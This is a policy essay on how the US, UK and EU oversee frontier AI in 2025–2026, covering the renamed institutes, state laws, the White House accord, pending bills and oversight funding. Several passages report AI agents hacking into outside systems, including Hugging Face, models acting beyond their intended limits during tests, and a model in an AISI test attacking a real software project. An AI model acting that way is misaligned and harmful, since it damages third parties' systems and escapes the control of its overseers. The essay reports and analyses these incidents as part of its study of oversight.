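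The US AI Safety Institute followed on 3 June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would still test models under voluntary agreements, but would also help ensure American dominance of international AI standards and protect American companies from foreign regulation. The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

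Critics saw the renaming of the British institute as a retreat. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the original mandate, which is true of the work on social harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* described a turn towards defence and warned that frontier models could endanger national security. The timing also suggested a change of priorities, because on the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services and promote economic growth. It was therefore seeking business from a company whose models AISI tested.

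Others thought that less had changed. Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor as technology secretary, said AISI's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both had an interest in saying so, but AISI did keep most of its original programme. It clearly gave up only part of its work on harm to society, one of the four kinds of test planned in 2023. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle said the government could not ignore the possibility of risks from "the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. In the same statement, he presented security as a condition for economic growth (Parallel Parliament, 2025; UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Carvao (2025) thought the American change kept the administration's commitment to standards but shifted the emphasis to secure innovation.

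A narrower remit may well have helped both institutes survive. Ministers who dislike hearing about bias may still want to know whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, had made enemies by straying from its original job. In 2025 the US AI centre was as vulnerable as the Cyber Safety Review Board, since both were young, had no founding statute and faced a new president from the other party.

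The milder reading is more convincing for Britain. AISI kept its staff and its subject, and its access and powers were no worse than before because they had always depended on persuasion. The American case is more mixed. The centre kept its testing programme but gained a duty to promote American standards and oppose foreign regulation. This is close to a dual mandate, so its score for independence should fall from "partly" to "no". The word "demonstrable" could also discourage the centre from studying dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet, although it was founded largely to study them.

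The revocation of Biden's order was a bigger loss than either name change because it ended companies' duty to report large models and safety test results. That duty, which lasted less than 15 months, was the only part of the American system that did not depend on companies' consent.

### California and New York

Two states partly replaced that duty. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The new law applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours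 if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to the version legislators had passed. The agreed version requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

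California passed an AI incident law less than three years after ChatGPT's release, far sooner than Congress acted on cyberattacks after the Morris worm. The law requires the companies that make the models, not the victims, to report incidents. But neither state required approval before sale or gave officials a general right to test a model. California created no inspectorate, so it depends heavily on companies and their employees to report problems honestly.

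California's role resembles that of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which made recombinant DNA rules compulsory when Congress would not. California has even more bargaining power, because most of the leading American AI companies are based there, but unlike Cambridge it faced opposition from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that month, the Trump administration's action plan proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, although it also said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws". On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month.

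## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change the response?

At the start of 2026, none of the United States, Britain and the European Union could force a company to hand over a frontier model for testing. By December the European Union could, but only because a law that legislators agreed in 2023 had reached its enforcement date. The year's incidents alarmed the public and caused a lot of activity in Washington and London, but they led to no new powers for any oversight body. The main American response was a promise by the companies to police themselves. The US AI centre lost its director and stopped publishing its research.

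### What alarmed governments

In April Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. This resembled a scientists' warning because the developer itself announced the hazard.

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test acted outside their intended limits, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

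In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. With concern this widespread, public indifference would not explain a weak government response to the incidents.

### A bill for the US AI centre

Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had already put forward a draft in early June that would write existing AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a narrower bill by Obernolte, which would make the US AI centre a statutory body.

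Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee agreed the centre should exist but not on its size. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress had allowed for 2026. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed five times as much, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

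The bill would mainly improve the centre's score on the second test, staff and budget. A president could no longer abolish the centre by executive order, but Congress could still defund it, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment. Based on Roll Call's description of the bill, the centre would still rely on companies' consent.

At the same meeting, the committee voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives researchers and students computing power and data. It is mostly capability funding, though Obernolte argued that it would help academics develop trustworthy AI and keep advanced research from happening only inside large companies. The committee also backed a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems, similar to the public catalogue of software flaws. Legislators of both parties could evidently agree on research, voluntary programmes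 and a testing centre without powers.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up Obernolte and Trahan's broader bill in September and add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In 1937 legislators had responded to the elixir deaths in the same way, by adding a clause to a bill they already had, but the president at that time was willing to sign the bill.

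### The White House accord

In mid-September, President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But he and House Speaker Mike Johnson also invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the US AI centre was later renamed to match.

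The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as their designers intend. They also promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, to have independent auditors assess the models, and to have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the company's controls. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing them.

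The agreement's backers disagreed about its purpose. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The text does not settle the matter, because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

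### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump told reporters on the day of the accord that he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which looks more like a policy coordination group than a safety board. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) names three co-leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

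Some of these people run agencies with legal powers over companies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a company that deceives its customers. But the force has no known right to examine a model or halt a release. It also has a clear conflict of interest. Trump said it would help the United States continue to lead the world in AI, and the government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race that "we intend to win". Kupor is a former managing partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, which invests in AI companies.

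In early December the task force met the six companies and set a deadline for them to hire external auditors (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline is 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This improves on November, when the administration had still not explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises. Anyone can now see whether a company misses a date, but it is much harder to judge the quality of an audit when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

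Financial audits have the same weakness, but the law requires public companies to have them, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The accord uses a similar kind of auditor without that legal backing. Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows the financial audit system well.

### Should the companies police themselves?

The administration bases its case partly on competition. Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

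The administration also doubts that outsiders could do the job. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and examine such complex models. Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete. Officials who write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months may well regulate the wrong thing.

Some people outside the administration also like the approach. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's word "hoax", wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, so that Congress could then write some of them into law, with consequences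 for companies that broke them.

Tillis's version is the most persuasive, because companies know more than legislators about how to control their models. Biologists wrote the first recombinant DNA rules for much the same reason. But complexity is a better reason to hire expert inspectors than to do without them, and British and American officials had already tested frontier models. Rapid change is a reason to avoid rigid rules, but a permanent staff could revise its tests as the technology changed.

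Trump also said that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. That approach works reasonably well against a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank, but less well when a model attacks somebody and no person intended it to. A class action over the Hugging Face attack may help settle who is liable. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and cannot excuse itself by saying that the model acted autonomously.

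Critics got new evidence on the day of the signing, when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that, according to company emails, executives had wanted faster testing and the extra security checks did not happen. If the report is right, some OpenAI staff saw the danger but could not get their managers to act. The accord addresses this problem directly by promising oversight staff more authority, but the same managers decide how much is enough.

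In the Senate, the Democrat Maria Cantwell called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. That claim is too strong, because the threat of regulation or lawsuits also gives companies good reason to improve their controls. Peer pressure also worked for the nuclear industry's INPO, but only with a regulator backing it, and the accord has no comparable backing.

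AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. This is a reason to want model testers who do not answer to the White House, though it does not prove that the donations shaped the accord.

### The condition of the US AI centre

By November the centre's staff were doing roughly that. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 8 November 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

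The centre had been in trouble for months. In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, has also served as its acting director. Other staff have left. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

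Critics fear that White House officials might alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such decisions. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more of both.

Both sides can cite PSAC as a precedent, because one president gave it influence and another abolished it. Reporting to the White House could likewise make the centre more influential for a while. But most of PSAC's members had careers and reputations outside the government, while the centre's staff depend on the government for their jobs, so disagreeing with the White House is riskier for them.

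The end of publication may be the greater loss. A body that cannot issue orders, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, depends on other people learning what it has found. If only the White House and the developer see a test result, customers, legislators and rival laboratories cannot act on it. Some results, such as instructions for making a weapon, are kept secret for good reason, but a general description of how a model performed seldom needs to be.

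The Associated Press contrasts the US AI centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison is a little unfair, because that agency can buy any car from a dealer. The centre can similarly test models that are already public, as it did with DeepSeek's, but it needs the developer's help to test a model before release, when the results are most useful.

Obernolte's bill would solve only part of this, by protecting the centre's existence in statute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was also established by statute, and it still went through deep staff cuts. To protect the centre's work, Congress would also have to decide who appoints the director, how long the director serves and what the centre must publish.

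### What happened in Congress

The centre's bill was one of many. Trahan argued that her bill with Obernolte would keep AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than in the national security agencies. Weeks later Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of his task force.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger law that Senate negotiators were considering. The draft would give companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models, but it would also override state laws. Independent Senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with traits that might lead to it. It would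 also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The table shows which of the five tests each proposal would do most to meet.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Test most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte | Puts the US AI centre into law and authorises its funding | Staff and budget |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Developers publish safety frameworks; overrides state AI laws for three years | Finding risks |
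| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Finding risks |
| Lieu and Moran | Requires a "kill switch"; Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Power to stop |
| Senate draft | Duty of care; government can block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws | Power to stop |
| Sanders and Casar | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced development | Power to stop |

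The proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test AI shows how easily a dual mandate can return. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to make sure it continued. The department is a sensible choice in one respect, because its laboratories have long experience of dangerous technology. But those laboratories are also central to the Genesis Mission, the government's main programme for using AI in science, so the department would be testing a technology it promotes.

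None of these proposals had become law by early December. On 29 September, the day of the accord, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He asked for unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

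Trump's opposition is the simplest explanation, but legislators also disagreed about state laws. Many Republicans and companies wanted one national standard, while some Democrats and safety advocates feared that a weak federal law would override stronger protections in states such as California. That fear is reasonable, because a law that required companies to publish a safety plan and blocked states from doing more could reduce oversight. The accord probably also made a vote less urgent, since members who preferred not to vote could wait to see whether it worked.

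The bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders again called for a pause and a ban. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that their original bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. A narrower ban would be easier to defend against that objection, but it would still need the support of a president who opposes slowing AI down, or enough votes to override his veto.

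### Britain's plans

In October 2026 the British government set out measures that included considering a duty to report AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It also began planning for incidents involving AI agents.

The government had introduced the bill in November 2025 to protect essential services, such as power and health care, and the data centres and computing firms that serve them. Under the original text, an organisation would have to give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Using this bill for AI would let officials add to legislation already in progress instead of starting another bill. But a law about attacks on computer networks may not suit a laboratory whose own model misbehaves during a test.

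Near misses are probably worth reporting, since a warning from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was neglected before Three Mile Island. But a near miss is harder to define in an AI laboratory, because testers deliberately provoke models into bad behaviour. A broad definition could give officials too many routine test results to review, and a narrow one would let companies decide what counts.

In October, AISI published an investigation of a test it had run in July with internet access switched on, in which a model attacked a real software project. AISI says no harm resulted, but the episode shows that a testing body can cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent. To its credit, AISI disclosed its own failure at a time when its American counterpart was publishing nothing.

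The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Two years later AISI still needed the companies' consent to test their models.

The case for legal powers is still that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing, although opponents can point out that most leading Western companies have cooperated so far. Britain also has a problem that the United States does not, because most frontier developers are American and a company might respond to a British testing requirement by releasing its models in Britain later or not at all.

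These objections are stronger against a power to block releases than against a right to test. Parliament could give AISI a right of access and let ministers or an existing regulator decide whether to restrict a model, much as the United States divides the oversight of transport. Companies could no longer refuse access, but those that already cooperate would not have to change much.

### Europe delays some rules and starts enforcing others

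The European Union eased its AI rules in the summer of the incidents, but for unrelated reasons. The European Commission had proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The aim was to simplify the AI Act and give companies more time to comply, partly because the technical standards they needed were not ready.

The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. These are systems for uses such as hiring, where a mistake can seriously harm somebody. According to the National Law Review, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, a delay of a year.

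A delay can be sensible if companies cannot yet find out how to comply, but it also gives opponents more time to weaken the rules. Legislators also used the amendment to tighten the law by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of real people. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over their developers on 2 August, as planned. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

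The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or an order against a frontier developer by early December. Four months is too short to conclude much. Under the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine, against X in December 2025. The AI Office may also get what it wants by asking, since a company is more likely to answer an informal request if it knows a compulsory one could follow. The powers will matter most when the office asks for something a developer badly wants to keep secret, and the United States government may then take the developer's side.

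### The five tests in December 2026

The table repeats the three main bodies' scores from the end of 2024 and shows the changes since then. It also adds the Super Intelligence Force and the auditors that companies are to hire under the accord.

| Body | Finds risks | Own staff and budget | Access | Can stop | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| US AI centre | Yes | Partly | No | No | No (was partly) |
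| EU AI Office | Yes | Partly | Yes (was not yet) | Yes (was not yet) | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| The accord's auditors | Yes | Too early | No | No | Partly |

The AI Office's two improvements came from a law in force long before the incidents. The US AI centre had already fallen below "partly" for independence in 2025, and reporting to the White House weakened its position further. Its "partly" for staff and budget overstates its capacity, because it now has no permanent director.

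The auditors get "partly" for independence because they will be outside the companies but presumably paid by them. They fail on access because a company can leave the accord at any time. If Congress wrote the accord's audits into law and gave the auditors a right to see models, the third answer would become yes without the government having to build its own inspectorate.

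## How does public spending on AI oversight compare with spending on AI itself?

The US and British governments both put far more money into AI capability than into oversight, but the gap is much wider in the United States. Congress gave the US AI centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and in July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion for AI in science. Britain spends £66 million a year on AISI and about £400 million a year on AI through its main research funder.

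The comparison is rough. Governments often announce a sum without saying how many years it covers, and some of it may be relabelled existing funding. Some spending is also hard to classify. A strict count of oversight includes only money for bodies that examine AI systems for risks, while a looser one adds defence against people who might use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons.

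### The United States

The AI centre's $10 million matched its funding in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It came out of at least $55 million that Congress set aside for AI work at NIST, the centre's parent agency, as Federal Budget IQ reports. The rest goes to measurement research and standards, which help testers but also help companies sell AI.

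For fiscal 2027 the administration wanted to more than double the centre's funding, from $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the requested total as $28 million. The centre's increase was the only programme increase in the submission, which would have cut NIST's total budget by more than half, although two-thirds of that cut came from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added.

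The increase is only partly for oversight. About $11 million of it would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST justifies the whole increase as a way to speed up innovation and achieve American dominance of the AI market.

In a report on its spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered the centre less, up to $15 million, and told NIST to use part of it for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The Senate's draft would give NIST $1.1 billion in all, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no figure for the centre. Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The government was running on a stopgap law that expires on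 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under such laws, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate.

Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An amendment he withdrew would have raised that to $100 million a year. An authorisation only sets a level that Congress may fund, so Congress could pass the bill and still give the centre only $10 million. At a hearing in July, Obernolte repeated that the centre needed close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it could use more but did not name a sum.

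Kratsios announced the $5 billion at the same hearing. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. The pledge also gives a first idea of the scale of the Genesis Mission, which had no defined budget when the White House announced it in November 2025. But the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. So some of the $5 billion may be money scientists would have received anyway, perhaps for other subjects.

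### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million each financial year. At the exchange rate of October 2026 that is about $89 million, almost nine times what the American centre gets, though ABC News puts the ratio at about eight to one. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends roughly 70 times as much on its testing body relative to GDP.

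On 24 October 2026 the government announced more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way to spread the benefits of AI, help British firms grow and protect the country. The government gave no total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the listed items to £621 million:

- AISI gets £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.
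- Cyber defence gets £130 million. This includes £70 million for a centre that looks for vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", of which £25 million is a challenge fund for British innovators.
- Biosecurity gets £165 million, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for tracking dangerous germs and developing medical countermeasures.
- The other £206 million includes £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, £60 million for research and procurement, and £18 million for a chip-design academy.

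Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes AISI's £120 million as additional money, but neither it nor EconoTimes gives the period the money covers. Over one year, it would nearly triple AISI's budget. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, a rise of about 60 percent, and over five years the rise would be 36 percent.

Britain had already committed much more to AI itself than to overseeing it. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes the Sovereign AI programme as a £500 million bet on British founders. UK Research and Innovation, which funds most public research, has a four-year, £1.6 billion AI strategy, according to DSIT, the science and technology department. The government has also put over £1.5 billion into the public research computers that AISI shares.

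### The European Union

The cost of the EU's AI Office is harder to estimate because the office sits inside a larger European Commission department. If each of its roughly 140 staff cost €200,000 a year in all, which is probably a high estimate, the office would cost €28 million a year. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The fund is about 700 times the office's estimated annual cost.

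### The sums side by side

The table lists public money in the two countries with published figures. "Defence" means protection against attackers who use AI, and only the looser count includes it as oversight.

| Country | Item | Kind | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | AI centre, current | Oversight | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Roll Call |
| US | AI centre, House spending bill | Oversight | Up to $15m | Fiscal 2027 | House Appropriations Committee |
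| US | AI centre, administration's request | Oversight | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | NIST |
| US | AI centre, Obernolte's bill | Oversight | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Roll Call |
| US | AI centre, withdrawn amendment | Oversight | $100m a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Roll Call |
| US | AI in science, including the Genesis Mission | Capability | $5bn | Not given | Kovac |
| Britain | AISI, current | Oversight | £66m a year | Every year | AI Security Institute |
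| Britain | AISI, October addition | Oversight | £120m | Not given | EconoTimes |
| Britain | Cyber defence | Defence | £130m | Not given | EconoTimes |
| Britain | Biosecurity | Defence | £165m | Not given | EconoTimes |
| Britain | Rest of the October package | Mostly capability | £206m | Mostly not given | EconoTimes |
| Britain | Sovereign AI | Capability | £500m | Not given | UK government |
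| Britain | Research strategy | Capability | £1.6bn | Four years | DSIT |
| Britain | Public computers | Shared | Over £1.5bn | Not given | AI Security Institute |

For scale, the private Stargate plan for data centres, at $500 billion, equals 50,000 years of the US AI centre's current funding.

### Working out the ratios

The simplest way to compare the countries is by how much each spends on oversight for every 100 dollars or pounds it spends on capability.

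In the United States, the comparison depends on how quickly agencies spend the $5 billion pledge. If they spent it in one year, the centre's $10 million would come to 20 cents for every $100 of AI spending. If they spread it over five years, at $1 billion a year, the figure would be $1. On the five-year assumption, the House's offer would come to $1.50, Obernolte's bill to $2, the administration's request to $2.70 and the withdrawn amendment to $10. All these figures somewhat overstate US oversight spending relative to AI spending, because they leave out military AI and any civilian AI research outside the pledge.

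In Britain, the research strategy costs £400 million a year. The £500 million for Sovereign AI, spread over the same four years, adds £125 million a year, bringing the total to £525 million. AISI's £66 million is therefore about £12.60 for every £100 spent on AI itself. Including the public computers, spread over five years, would lower this to £8, but AISI runs tests on those computers, so counting them only as capability is a little unfair.

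The October package raises the British figure. If all of it covers three years, AISI gets £106 million a year and capability gets about £594 million, or £18 for AISI per £100 for capability. The figure would be £25 if the package covered one year and £16 if it covered five.

The definition of oversight matters even more than the period. The next table keeps the three-year assumption and adds first cyber defence, then biosecurity, to the oversight side. The last column excludes each of them from both oversight and capability until it is added to oversight.

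| What counts as oversight | Share of the £621m package | Oversight per £100 of capability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI only | 19% | £18 |
| AISI and cyber defence | 40% | £25 |
| AISI, cyber defence and biosecurity | 67% | £34 |

News coverage stretched the definition further. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) applies the word "security" in its headline to the whole package, including the chip-design academy. Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (2026) reports the cyber money separately. By Budget day, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gave a combined figure of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms.

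The looser count is partly justified, because a laboratory that detects an outbreak of an AI-designed germ early could save more lives than another round of model testing. But the laboratory's work would not show whether a developer's next model is dangerous. Like the emergency team founded after the Morris worm, the cyber money helps possible victims without examining the product. The Biosecurity Lab will also use AI itself.

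The strict count is the better measure of whether anybody is checking the developers, because the looser count can be very misleading. In the American case, the House report also offers NIST up to $6 million for standards on screening orders of synthetic DNA, and including that money raises the House's figure from $1.50 to $2.10 per $100. Adding the whole $2.4 billion that a House bill would give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would raise it to about $242. The United States would then appear to spend more on AI oversight than on AI, even though that agency spends much of its time on ordinary hacking.

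### The Human Genome Project's share

The Human Genome Project is the best-known case of a science programme that reserved part of its budget for studying its consequences. The international project, led by the United States, ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to read all of a person's DNA. Its American funders spent 3 to 5 percent of their yearly project budgets on ethical, legal and social research. James Watson announced the plan when he took charge of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Congress later required NIH to spend at least 5 percent.

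The same share of the $5 billion pledge would be $150–250 million, or $30–50 million a year over five years. The US AI centre's current budget is well below that range, and even the administration's request is just below it. AISI's budget is far above it.

Oversight funding set as a share of the budget grows with the technology, without a new debate in the legislature every year. But the genome money mostly paid academics to study questions such as genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers. Their work informed later laws, but it did not create a body that could inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment. A government could likewise meet a 5 percent target for AI by funding useful scholarship without paying anyone to test AI systems.

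### Regulators paid by the firms they regulate

In nuclear power and medicines, by contrast, much of the money for oversight comes from industry. Since 1990 Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. That budget is more than $900 million a year, about 90 times the US AI centre's. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug. Fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human medicines.

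A regulator may go easy on the companies that pay its staff. A compulsory fee reduces this risk because a company, unlike an auditor's client, cannot stop paying after an unwelcome decision. But the FDA's fees are less secure, because the law that authorizes them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over what the money will buy.

The industry mainly wanted speed. The FDA agreed to deadlines, and its reviews became much faster, which answered some of Peltzman's and Wardell's complaints about delay. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis. If they were right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees, and Congress could have the fees without the deadlines.

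Leading AI companies could easily afford a fee. The $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed would cost the six that signed the White House accord less than $17 million each if they split it equally. Such a fee also has a precedent in technology, since the European Commission charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them.

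Britain has instead accepted voluntary help. OpenAI will give the Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits and technical support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) counts these commitments towards the lab's backing of up to £300 million, so the two companies could supply two-thirds of it. The lab will study germs rather than oversee AI companies, which limits the conflict of interest. But AISI tests both companies' models, and ministers who want the lab to succeed may be reluctant to upset its largest backers. A compulsory fee would raise the money without ministers owing the companies a favour.

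### Is evaluation cheap?

An oversight body with a small budget can still be effective, because the developer has already paid to train the model and the tester only has to run it. Companies often provide early access, and testers can share tools such as AISI's Inspect. A laboratory might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that a few dozen good researchers could test in weeks.

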